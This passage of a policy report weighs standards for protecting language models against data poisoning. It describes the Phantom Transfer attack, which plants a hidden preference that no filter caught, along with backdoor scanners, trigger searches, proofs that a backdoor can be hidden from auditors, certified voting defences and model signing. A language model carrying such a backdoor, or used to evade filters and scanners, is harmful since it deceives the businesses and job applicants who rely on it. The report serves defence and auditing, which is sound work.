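There is a good case for preferring the hash check to the outcome requirement. Two assessors who read the same log will reach the same answer, and a small firm can work out in advance what it must do and how much that will cost. With the outcome requirement, one assessor might plant ten fake profiles and another a thousand. A firm that wants to do as little as possible can choose an easy test and justify it persuasively, and a conscientious firm can't tell whether it has done enough. The dispute over "authoritative sources" and the misreading of "addressable" suggest that these problems arise in practice.

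However, precise rules can also encourage firms to do the minimum. The recruitment firm could run its hash check perfectly and never look at the scraped profiles. The HIPAA proposal also only partly supports the case for precise rules. It would make far more of the rule mandatory, but it still uses open wording for encryption and passwords, where a named technique could soon be obsolete.

The PCI model addresses the complaint about uncertainty, since a business that wants specific instructions can follow the defined approach. It also puts the burden of proof on any business that wants to do something else. The complaint about auditing is harder to address for poisoning, because an independent assessor can hold a business to an outcome only if that outcome can be measured reliably.

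Some precise requirements should last because they don't depend on what an attack looks like. For example, a rule requiring the recruitment firm to record the address and collection date of every page, or to keep an untouched copy of the model, would help the firm trace and undo a poisoning attack that nobody had foreseen when the committee wrote the rule. But a rule requiring a particular poison filter would need replacing as soon as attackers learned to get past it.

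## Can anyone test whether a model has been poisoned?

No test can yet show that a large language model is free of poisoning. Testers can show narrower things, such as that a file hasn't changed since its publisher signed it, or that a scanner finds most backdoors of a certain kind. When a standard requires more, as EN 304 223 does with its rule that systems must "withstand" attacks, the assessor has to rely on what the developer says.

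A tester's access limits what they can find out. The recruitment firm can read its scraped profiles before training on them, but it has only the finished weights of the open model it downloaded. Its customers have neither the profiles nor the weights and can only question the product.

### Filtering the training data

A filter searches a dataset for poisoned examples and removes them before training. Some filters count unusual words, some turn each example into a list of numbers and look for outliers, and some use a language model to judge each example. All of them need access to the data and rely on poisoned examples looking different from clean ones.

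This assumption holds for many attacks. In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues tried two ordinary filters on an older attack that plants an odd keyword, and both found every poisoned example. They then designed an attack that leaves nothing obvious to find.

In this attack, the researchers told one AI model (the teacher) to favour a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to ordinary questions. They then deleted every answer in which a keyword search or an AI judge found a trace of the preference. The remaining answers looked like material for teaching a model to be brief. For example, the teacher answered "A software intermediary" when asked what an API is.

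The researchers fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked each one 50 questions about its favourite things. These models named the target far more often than models trained on clean answers, which almost never did. Answers written by Google's Gemma 3 also passed the preference to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Earlier experiments of this kind had mostly failed when the two models were unrelated.

The team tried eleven defences, including a control that deleted a random tenth of the data. Some were stronger than any real company could manage. One AI judge received a full description of the attack and its target, and another defence had a different model paraphrase every answer. In the main tests, no filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which the same kinds of filter wrongly flagged clean ones.

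The table gives the percentage of answers that named the target after each defence.

| Student model and target | Random tenth deleted | Judge that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, UK | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
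| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, UK | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing lowered the figure in seven of the eight cases, sometimes by more than half, but it didn't reliably stop the attack. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from paraphrasing and from the judge marginal, which is fair for the judge but understates the effect of paraphrasing. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison completely removed the preference for Stalin but left the other three targets at between 34% and 56%.

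The attack has a large practical limit, since the attacker supplied the whole dataset in the main experiments. Success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not on their number as with the backdoors in the Souly experiments. Two thousand poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Someone who plants a few fake career profiles therefore couldn't use this method, but a supplier who sells the recruitment firm a ready-made dataset might. The researchers tested only preferences and short answers, and didn't check whether human reviewers would notice what the software missed.

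These results expose a weakness in rules that rely on inspecting data. The recruitment firm could meet its duty to apply "checks and sanitisation" with a better filter than any on the market and still train a model that learns a supplier's hidden preference. An assessor can confirm that the filter ran and measure how well it catches known kinds of poison, but a clean result is weak evidence against an attack designed to pass the filter. Since this attack needs a large share of the data to come from one hostile source, checking who produced the data would probably help more. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with checks on whole datasets and audits of the trained model.

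### Scanning the finished model

A company that downloads a model usually can't see its training data, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI on this problem from 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is quick, but works much less well on large models than on small ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing power, but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions.

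*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find a backdoor's trigger through weight analysis. The method compares a suspect model with the base model it was fine-tuned from, and calculates how strongly the changes act on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless because every fine-tune of the same base tends to boost the same tokens, so the method also needs about five clean fine-tunes to show what is normal. It then picks the token whose score is most unusual. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates.

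The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, and the adjusted version flagged none of six clean models. But when Khilar acted as an attacker who knew about the score and trained models to keep it low, the method missed the trigger in all eight, and the backdoors still worked every time. The experiments also don't cover models much larger than a billion parameters. The recruitment firm would also need a trustworthy copy of the model its publisher started from, and no such copy exists if the publisher trained the model from scratch.

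Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs neither a base model nor any knowledge of the backdoor. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training data, and of poisoned models to memorise the poison especially well. The scanner works in three steps:

1. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, which often makes the model repeat pieces of its training data.
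2. It searches the output for short strings that might be triggers.
3. It ranks these strings by their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the answer much more predictable.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. It needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that a company offers only through an API.

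For backdoors that produce a fixed response, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Results were less consistent when the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which can take many forms. A backdoor that favours one certificate in a ranking would also produce varied outputs, so the scanner would be less reliable at detecting the kind the recruitment firm faces.

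The memorisation idea also has exceptions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a backdoor triggered by a style of writing, an obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated samples was related to the backdoor. This tested only the premise, not the full scanner, but a trigger with no fixed wording gives the model no particular string to memorise.

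### How often would a scanner be wrong?

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1%, and a model-sharing site scans 10,000 models, ten of which have a backdoor. At the reported detection rate, the scanner would find about nine of the ten, but it would also flag about 100 clean models. More than nine in ten alarms would be false, and someone would have to investigate each alarm.

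Some alarms would also be hard to classify, because a scan can't show whether anyone intended the weakness it finds. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural Trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. For instance, a model may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and an attacker can exploit this much like a planted trigger. A standard could avoid the classification problem by requiring tests for hidden triggers regardless of how they got there.

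The largest recent test of trigger searches gave mixed results. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 poisoned models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed an auditor has the weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model. Three methods that use the model's internal gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one, but found other strings that broke the model's safety training.

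A simpler method did better. The researchers tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time on roughly 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates, which a real auditor can't be sure of doing. The method also becomes impractical for longer triggers, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token triggers.

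Coming first isn't always meaningful either. One model in the test was so fragile that 97% of randomly chosen tokens made it label harmful requests as safe. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a model should worry a buyer whether or not somebody poisoned it.

They also found that some backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness, by up to ten percentage points. Sun and colleagues saw almost no change in their poisoned models' scores, but their three benchmarks measured general ability and didn't include TruthfulQA. Adding a truthfulness test would cost a company little. But the ten-point shift is relative to an otherwise identical clean model, which a company that downloaded the poisoned one doesn't have.

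Auditors without access to the weights have to question the model. Draganov and colleagues tried this on models poisoned to prefer Reagan. When they asked direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", an AI judge suspected something in every test of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. The questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one in either case.

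Better scanners may not close this gap completely. Khilar summarises proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any auditor with realistic computing power. One result holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. The proofs don't cover an attacker who can only add examples to somebody else's training data, and a separate theoretical argument suggests that backdoors learned this way can be found. In principle, the recruitment firm therefore has more reason to worry about the publisher of its model than about people who post fake profiles.

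A possible alternative is to look for signs of poisoning while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple probes of a model's internal activity could detect when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The probes worked without information about the trigger. However, the experiments were controlled. A company would also have to run the probes continuously and could not rely on a certificate from a single test.

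### Planting poison on purpose

A tester can also poison a system deliberately, which would be necessary under the outcome requirement for the recruitment firm. The tester can then measure how far the rankings move and count how many fake profiles get past the firm's usual filters.

This needs the firm's cooperation, its data and enough computing power to train a second model. Fine-tuning takes little enough computing power to make that practical. Few laboratories would pre-train a large model twice for an audit, so they would have to test smaller models and assume that the results also hold for large ones.

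The result also depends on which attack designs the tester tries. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the attack on one model, Qwen-3-8B, succeeded 46.5% of the time on average across 16 designs, but 91.5% of the time with the most effective one. A tester who picked a typical design would have reported about half the real exposure. The attack also became much weaker when the models learned from the whole of each example instead of only the answer, so the firm learns little from a test unless the test uses the firm's own training settings.

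A planted test measures how well the firm's process handles new poison, but it can't show whether the downloaded model came with a backdoor.

Planted poison is also the best way to check the scanners. A laboratory can mix poisoned and clean models, hide which is which, and measure how often each scanner is right. IARPA ran its competitions on hidden data, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard. A standard could require scanners to pass such a test, which would give assessors comparable error rates. But the test would need regular updates. Reese and colleagues found that a detector built for one kind of AI often failed on another, and Hughes and colleagues don't think the backdoors in their own benchmark are the most dangerous kind. They worry more about backdoors triggered by a model's situation than by a particular word.

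### A guarantee by majority vote

Filters and scanners can fail against an attack that their designers didn't expect, but a certified defence has a guarantee that covers every attack up to a stated size. The best-known certified defence against poisoning is deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi (2020) developed for models that sort inputs into classes.

The developer splits the training data into *k* parts that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each part, and lets the models vote on every answer. A hash of each example determines its part. The hash depends only on that example, so an attacker who adds one example can't move any of the others.

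Adding or removing one example therefore changes one part, which affects one model and at most one vote. The worst outcome is that this vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. Suppose the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂. After *r* changes, the winner still has at least *n*₁ − *r* votes and the runner-up has at most *n*₂ + *r*. The winner is certain to stay ahead as long as

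*n*₁ − *r* > *n*₂ + *r*, or equivalently *r* < (*n*₁ − *n*₂) ÷ 2.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether an applicant belongs on the shortlist, with 700 for "yes", 250 for "no" and 50 for "unsure". Each vote that switches from "yes" to "no" narrows the 450-vote gap by two, so 225 changes can at worst produce a tie at 475 votes each. If the tie-breaking rule favours "yes", 225 changes can't alter the result. If it favours "no", the guarantee stops at 224. "Unsure" would need about 325 changes to catch up, so it doesn't affect the guarantee. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the guarantee covers 112 replacements either way.

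The developer doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned or what the attacker wants. An auditor can recalculate the guarantee from the models' votes. Training also has to be repeatable, with fixed random seeds, so an auditor could retrain a few of the models and check that their votes stay the same.

The guarantee comes with lower accuracy because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With 50 parts, the vote was right 70% of the time, and for at least half of the test pictures the correct answer was safe against nine changes. With 1,000 parts, accuracy fell to 45%. Using fewer parts limits the guarantee, because with *k* parts even a unanimous vote can't guarantee safety against more than *k*/2 changes.

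Training time is less of an obstacle than it seems. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained 16 smaller models, each on one part of the data, in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized model. But every model has to vote on every input, so the 16 took almost six times as long to classify the test pictures.

### Why the vote doesn't suit large language models

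A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If poison changes the third word of an answer, the votes on the fourth word no longer apply to the same sentence. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains that this makes a separate guarantee for each token unsound. Voting on whole answers is sound, but the models may each word their answer differently, so no answer gets many votes.

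Ghitu and Wicker adapted the method to text. Their most impressive result is for an agent that chooses which software tool to use, a task with a limited number of answers. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a 1-billion-parameter language model on each part. In the typical test case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent choose a different tool. The agent was right 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning. However, one answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Using more processors could bring the time back down but would cost more.

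Guarantees for free text were much weaker. With 20 models and an attacker who could make nine changes, the wording was guaranteed to stay the same for between zero and two tokens on average. A guarantee against one particular harmful sentence lasted longer, about eight or nine tokens in the basic version. The vote seems to protect better in practice than it is guaranteed to. In the worst case that Ghitu and Wicker tested, a real attack succeeded 49% of the time against a single model but only 6% against the vote.

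These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies started from the same base model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote. To also cover pre-training, a developer would have to pre-train hundreds of models.

A rough calculation shows why nobody would do this: few people would want to use models as small as the method requires. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents with the same 70% to 25% split of votes, a developer would need about 1,100 models. The largest training set in the Souly experiments had 260 billion tokens, which would leave about 236 million for each model. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 12 million parameters, while the model actually trained on the full set had 13 billion.

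### What a signature proves

Provenance controls record where a model or dataset came from and reveal whether anyone has changed it since, but they don't test for poison.

The simplest control is a hash, but an intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace a hash published beside it. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher hashes every file and signs the list of hashes with a private key that only the publisher holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and an intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a tampered file.

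The signature has to cover more than the weights. A model usually comes with configuration files, a vocabulary and the code that runs it, and OWASP warns that a change to any of these could introduce malicious behaviour. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has been working on a common specification for signing the whole collection.

Like a hash, a signature reveals whether someone changed the model after publication, but not whether it was already poisoned. It proves that the holder of a certain key approved these exact files, but not that the holder was honest or careful, or that nobody had stolen the key.

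An AI bill of materials lists what went into a system, such as the base model, datasets and software, with their versions. The idea comes from software bills of materials, which list a program's components. Like the recruitment firm's records of scraped pages, it is most useful after someone discovers an attack, because it shows which products used the poisoned dataset.

An auditor can check that every item on the list exists and matches its hash. Checking that the list is complete is much harder. A developer could leave out a dataset, perhaps because of a copyright dispute, and the finished weights would not plainly show the omission. To find it, the auditor would have to watch the training or repeat it from the listed materials, which is realistic for a small fine-tune but rarely for a large pre-trained model.

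### What an auditor can verify now

| Requirement | What an auditor can verify now | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Sign models and check signatures | That the files match what the key holder signed | That the model was clean when signed |
| Keep a bill of materials | That the listed items exist and match their hashes | That the list is complete |
| Filter training data | That the filter ran, and how much known poison it catches | That the data contains no poison of an unknown kind |
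| Scan the finished model | The result, and the scanner's error rates on test models | That the model has no backdoor outside the scanner's range |
| Test with planted poison | How the process copes with the planted attack, if the developer gives access | That the test used the same data and settings as the real product |
| Use a certified defence | The size of the guarantee for each answer | That the base model was clean |
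| Have no backdoor | Nothing conclusive for a large language model | Almost everything |

The upper rows are the easiest to audit but provide the least evidence about whether a model is poisoned. A standard made up only of these would produce consistent audit results but would not cover the attacks that matter most to the recruitment firm. The middle rows provide more evidence, but only if the standard specifies the test conditions. "Scan the model for backdoors" lets a company choose a weak scanner. If the standard required a scanner that finds at least 85% of the backdoors in a hidden test set, with a stated rate of false alarms, two assessors would reach the same result. The poisoning clause in prEN 18282 would need this kind of detail to meet the Commission's demand for reproducible tests.

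Some developers' assurances are also more credible than others. A company that trained its own model can sign a statement about its data and face consequences if the statement is false. The recruitment firm can't say anything reliable about how its open model was trained, and the anonymous group that uploaded it may not answer questions.

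## Why would a company adopt a standard it is not forced to follow?

The group that published the recruitment firm's open model could have recorded where its training data came from, tested the model with planted poison and signed the files. That work costs money, and most of the benefit would go to the recruitment firm, its clients, and applicants who would otherwise lose out to holders of worthless certificates. A voluntary standard relies on companies paying for the work anyway.

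### A cost of 2 million and a saving of 1 million

The figures in this example are invented. A company sells a language model, and meeting a standard on poisoning would cost it 2 million euros a year in data checks, record-keeping and tests. Its own expected losses (the cost of an attack multiplied by its probability) would fall by 1 million. Everyone else's expected losses would fall by 5 million, because customers build products on the model and other people rely on those products.

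Spending 2 million to save 6 million is worthwhile overall, but the company would end up 1 million worse off, so it declines. A price premium, a contract condition or liability could change its decision.

| Situation | Result for the company if it complies (millions of euros) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | 1 − 2 = −1 | Declines |
| Customers together pay 1.5 million more for a compliant model | 1 + 1.5 − 2 = +0.5 | Complies |
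| A customer that brings in 1.5 million of profit refuses to buy otherwise | 1 + 1.5 − 2 = +0.5 | Complies |
| The company has to compensate others for 40% of their losses | 1 + 2 − 2 = +1 | Complies |

Any of these incentives would lead the company to adopt the standard once it is worth more than 1 million to the company. Liability reaches that point when the company must pay for more than a fifth of other people's losses.

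A price premium is hard to get because buyers can't see whether a model is clean. Suppose 3 million of the 5 million would go to customers, and the rest to people who never bought the model. If customers think a seller's claim to be compliant has a one in four chance of being true, the claim is worth at most 750,000 euros to them, and the company still declines to adopt the standard. Careless sellers can make the same claim for free, so careful sellers struggle to charge more and may stop taking care. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car.

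A contract condition has a different weakness because the customer usually checks a certificate rather than the model. If the company could get the same certificate with 300,000 euros of paperwork that reduces nobody's losses, it would be 1.2 million euros better off, compared with 0.5 million if it did the work properly. Liability doesn't reward empty paperwork unless a court accepts it as a defence, but victims have to trace the harm back to the model. If they manage this in only one case in five, the company expects to pay for 8% of other people's losses instead of 40%, and it again declines to adopt the standard.

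Nobody knows how much the standard would really save other parties, which the example put at 5 million euros. The known damage from poisoning is modest so far. If other parties saved only 500,000 euros, the standard would cost more than it saved, and the company would be right to refuse it. A voluntary standard has the advantage of allowing that refusal. However, the company would also refuse if the savings were 5 million, because other people's losses don't appear in its accounts.

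Companies also tend to report very low losses from cyber attacks. For its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed 2,112 businesses in late 2025 and asked victims what their most disruptive attack of the past year had cost. The median answer was £0, and only about one victim in twenty put the cost above £4,000. Most of these attacks were phishing, and the survey can't count attacks that nobody noticed, so the figures don't measure losses from poisoning. But a manager who remembers the past year's attacks as costing nothing is unlikely to spend much on preventing an unfamiliar kind.

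Most buyers don't ask about security either. Only 15% of businesses reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% looked further up the supply chain, where the publisher of a base model would often be. Among large businesses, 48% checked their immediate suppliers. When buyers do ask, sellers respond. One small technology business told DSIT's interviewers that it was looking into Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security, "purely because clients are asking for it". About 24% of businesses reported having controls in all five areas that the certificate covers, but only 5% held it, so many firms apparently have the controls but see no reason to get certified.

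### Signatures that nobody checks

Model publishers and users each have a reason to wait for the other before adopting signatures. Signing a model takes little effort, but the publisher gains almost nothing from it unless users check the signature. Users can't insist on signatures until most publishers sign, because they would have to reject nearly every model available.

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues, 2024) measured how common signing was on four sites where developers share their work. One was Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, where people can sign each change they make to a model's files.

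| Site | What people share there | Signed in 2023 | Signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (requires signing) | Java software | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (offers its own signing tool) | Packaged applications | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (dropped signatures in May 2023) | Python software | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (no policy) | AI models | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Of about 2 million changes on Hugging Face that year, 1,240 had a signature and 296 had a valid one. Schorlemmer and colleagues also found no increase in signing after well-known attacks, such as the SolarWinds breach of 2020, or after governments and industry groups published new standards recommending it. The sites' own rules affected how many people signed, and good tools affected whether they signed correctly.

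This evidence is discouraging for anyone who expects a published standard to spread by itself. But the researchers looked only for effects within six months, so they could have missed a slow change, and people who share Java software may differ in other ways from people who share models. The data also predate the current tools for signing models.

Those tools have made signing easier. NVIDIA now signs every version of the models it hosts in its catalogue. OpenSSF, the industry group behind the common signing format, worked with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. Automatic signing removes most of the work for authors, and Schorlemmer and colleagues found that people who sign once tend to keep signing.

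Checking model signatures has lagged behind. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, notes that companies still have to do it by hand when their systems download a model. Computing time doesn't explain the lag, because delivery took less than 0.1% longer when Kliukovkin's software calculated a file's hash during the download, although a separate check afterwards added up to 53%. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used program for running models, so that each company wouldn't have to set it up.

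A signature can also cover a different file from the one people use. Many people run a compressed copy of a model, which somebody else made to fit on an ordinary computer, and the developer's signature doesn't apply to that copy. A cautious user could repeat the compression and compare the results, but only with a record of the exact settings. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found that none recorded enough to repeat the compression.

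Little information was missing. Liu and Tsai took four collections that disclosed most of their settings, worked out two missing settings, and reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Recording the settings would take a copier very little time, but the benefit goes to users, few of whom ask for them. The standard file format also has no field for some of this information. But only 61 publishers published all 198 collections, so a change in the format or in a few dozen people's habits could fix much of the problem.

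### How many companies have done anything?

The UK survey has the best figures on ordinary businesses. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24% of that group, or roughly 7% of all businesses, had security practices to manage the risks. The question didn't cover poisoning or any particular standard, so a rule against pasting client files into a chatbot would probably count. The 31% also includes businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing to secure yet. Self-reports like these are also not very reliable. DSIT interviewed the person most responsible for cyber security at each business, and 18% of them didn't know whether their organisation held any of three common security certifications.

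A survey of senior security people is more encouraging. The World Economic Forum surveyed 804 executives, academics and public-sector security leaders for its 2026 outlook, and nearly twice as many as a year earlier had processes for judging the security of AI tools, according to AB, a magazine for accountants. The trend is probably real, but this group is far more interested in security than the average business is.

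Certificates are firmer evidence because they require an outside audit. EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard as the first international one for AI management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, obtained a certificate for four of its AI services in November 2024 and passed a follow-up audit a year later. The certificate shows that AWS has a working process for managing those services, but not that anyone tested their models for backdoors. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes the international rules for the auditors, which came out after AWS had its first certificate.

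It is hard to say how many other companies have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reproduces certificate counts for 16 standards, including 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard on information security, but it doesn't list ISO/IEC 42001.

Evidence on EN 304 223 and the British code behind it is weaker still, because there seems to be no public count of the companies that follow either. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports on research into whether firms that sell AI security services know of the two documents, and whether their tools would help customers apply them. This could show whether help is available, but not how many developers have used it. Early signs were not promising, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy says that during consultation on the code, many organisations already using AI reported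 minimal awareness of AI-specific security risks.

Lists of supporters are easier to find, but joining a list is a much smaller commitment for a company than changing how it trains a model. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* names Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the founders of the leading industry group in this area. An unofficial summary, ai-era.pages.dev's *CoSAI*, puts its membership at more than 40 in early 2026, with Meta among the latest to join. The coalition has produced guidance, including two research papers in May 2026. One of its original projects was to extend to AI models an existing framework for tracing software's origins. A company that helped write this guidance may well follow it, but membership doesn't prove that it does.

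The British government has collected signatures for two security schemes that are not specific to AI. About 60 firms had signed its Cyber Resilience Pledge by July 2026, according to ITPro's *UK’s Cyber Resilience Pledge gathers momentum as 60 firms sign up*. Under the other scheme, companies become "ambassadors" who agree to promote a voluntary code for software security, according to the UK government. A comment in RUSI's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* (2026) suggests that British policy often moves from a code of practice to a pledge, and then to regulation if too few companies sign up. A company that expects this might adopt the AI code early to spread the cost and have some say in the eventual rules.

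The companies that build the most capable models do publish research on poisoning. Anthropic researchers helped write the Souly study, and Microsoft publicly described its backdoor scanner. This work helps everyone, including competitors, so it goes somewhat beyond what the invented company would do. But a buyer can't learn from it how a developer screened the training data for the model it sells, or what the screening missed.

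### Too many frameworks and too few people

Companies that want to address poisoning first have to choose which security framework to follow. Lee, of the SANS Institute, a large provider of security training, said that students who ask which AI security framework to use "get different answers from their respected sources". In May 2026, SANS, NIST, OWASP and several other bodies that write such frameworks launched a joint effort called MOSAIC to make their guidance more consistent, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026).

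CoSAI is also a member of MOSAIC, a newer industry coalition that aims to reduce the number of overlapping efforts. CoSAI has much the same aim, and was founded partly because of what its *Mission and Scope* calls a "patchwork" of inconsistent guidelines.

Overlapping standards raise costs even when they largely agree, as several do because they draw on the same OWASP guide. The recruitment firm might organise its records around EN 304 223, then meet one client who wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and another who sends a questionnaire based on NIST's framework. The underlying work is similar, but someone has to document it again for each client. Waiting to see which framework becomes dominant can be sensible for a firm that can afford to organise its records only once.

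Small firms find all of this harder because much of the cost doesn't shrink with the size of the business. A company with ten employees needs nearly the same threat analysis for a downloaded model as a company with ten thousand. In the UK survey, the person in charge of cyber security at a micro business, the smallest size group, was usually the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager. Only 3% had a specialist IT job. Few of these people seem likely to write the justification that EN 304 223 requires for using a poorly documented model. Uptake of Cyber Essentials, a much simpler scheme, was 35% among large businesses and 12% among small ones. Some organisations told DSIT that they couldn't meet the scheme's terms, including a manufacturer whose machines depend on old software.

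Volunteers who maintain open-source models have even less reason to comply. They have no price to raise and no sales contract to lose, so two of the three remedies in the example don't work for them. If the duties become too heavy, they can stop publishing, which would hurt the small firms that rely on free models. Automatic signing at upload suits them better because the platform does it for them. Data vetting and poisoning tests are harder to automate, and a company that profits from a free model may be the only party with the money and the motive to pay for them.

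### Yoo's case for standards between companies

In the example, a standard costs the company that adopts it and benefits others. Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks this overlooks what companies gain. Yoo (2026) points out in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* that many AI systems involve several parties, such as data suppliers, base model developers, companies that fine-tune the models and companies that deploy them. Unless one company does everything, these parties have to be able to rely on one another.

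According to Yoo, standards make this possible by settling who handles which task, what information the parties exchange, and what each can expect of the others. They also give each party a benchmark for checking the others. Without standards, Yoo writes, the parties would have "to operate on the honor system". The company that sells the final product usually carries the most liability, so it has strong reasons to want reliable components.

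Poisoning illustrates the problem Yoo describes. The supplier of a dataset may assume that the model's developer will filter it, the developer may assume that the supplier already has, and the recruitment firm may assume that both have. Clear duties would prevent such gaps and could also save money. If 1,000 firms each spent 10,000 euros testing the same downloaded model, they would spend 10 million euros in total on work that its developer could perhaps do better for 2 million. EN 304 223 already assigns such duties, but it can't make an outside publisher accept them. The question of who is responsible when AI goes wrong was still open in May 2026, when CoSAI (2026) promoted a new framework to address it.

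Yoo's argument works best for duties that the other party can verify, such as signing files. No test can show that a model is free of backdoors, so the recruitment firm may badly want a clean model and still be unable to reward the developer who supplies one. Liability at the end of the supply chain doesn't solve this, because it gives the recruitment firm a motive to demand care from a publisher who may be anonymous and has nothing to lose.

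More disclosure would help, and Yoo wants developers to give downstream companies much more information about their training data than the usual short summaries. Many developers regard that information as a trade secret. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to disclose, among other things, the sources and amount of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block it, arguing partly that it forces developers to reveal trade secrets. Yoo also thinks downstream companies need to know what a developer has done to prevent attacks, but warns that publishing the details could help attackers. An independent auditor could reduce both problems by reading the records in confidence and publishing only the findings, though buyers would then have to trust the auditor.

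Yoo prefers standards to remain voluntary so that users can choose between them and replace those that stop working. He accepts that this can hinder adoption, that companies may compete to set the weakest rules, and that large firms may capture the process, but he argues that government rules have the same faults. His argument is fair on capture, and the secrecy around CEN-CENELEC's drafts gives it some support. It is less convincing on adoption, since a law, unlike a voluntary standard, can require a company to take account of losses that fall on other people.

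He also expects different industries to end up with different standards, perhaps with a shared core. That could make the overlap worse for a developer whose model is used in many kinds of products. Protecting base models against poisoning seems an obvious part of any shared core, because the same poisoned model could reach a hospital, a bank and a recruitment firm, and its developer would need to examine the training data only once.

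## What made earlier security standards spread or stall?

Internet engineers have faced much the same problem as the publisher of the recruitment firm's open model. Since the 1990s, they have asked companies to pay for protections that mostly benefit other people. Companies have responded with anything from rapid adoption to decades of indifference, depending largely on what they stood to lose by doing nothing.

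### Why early adopters lose out

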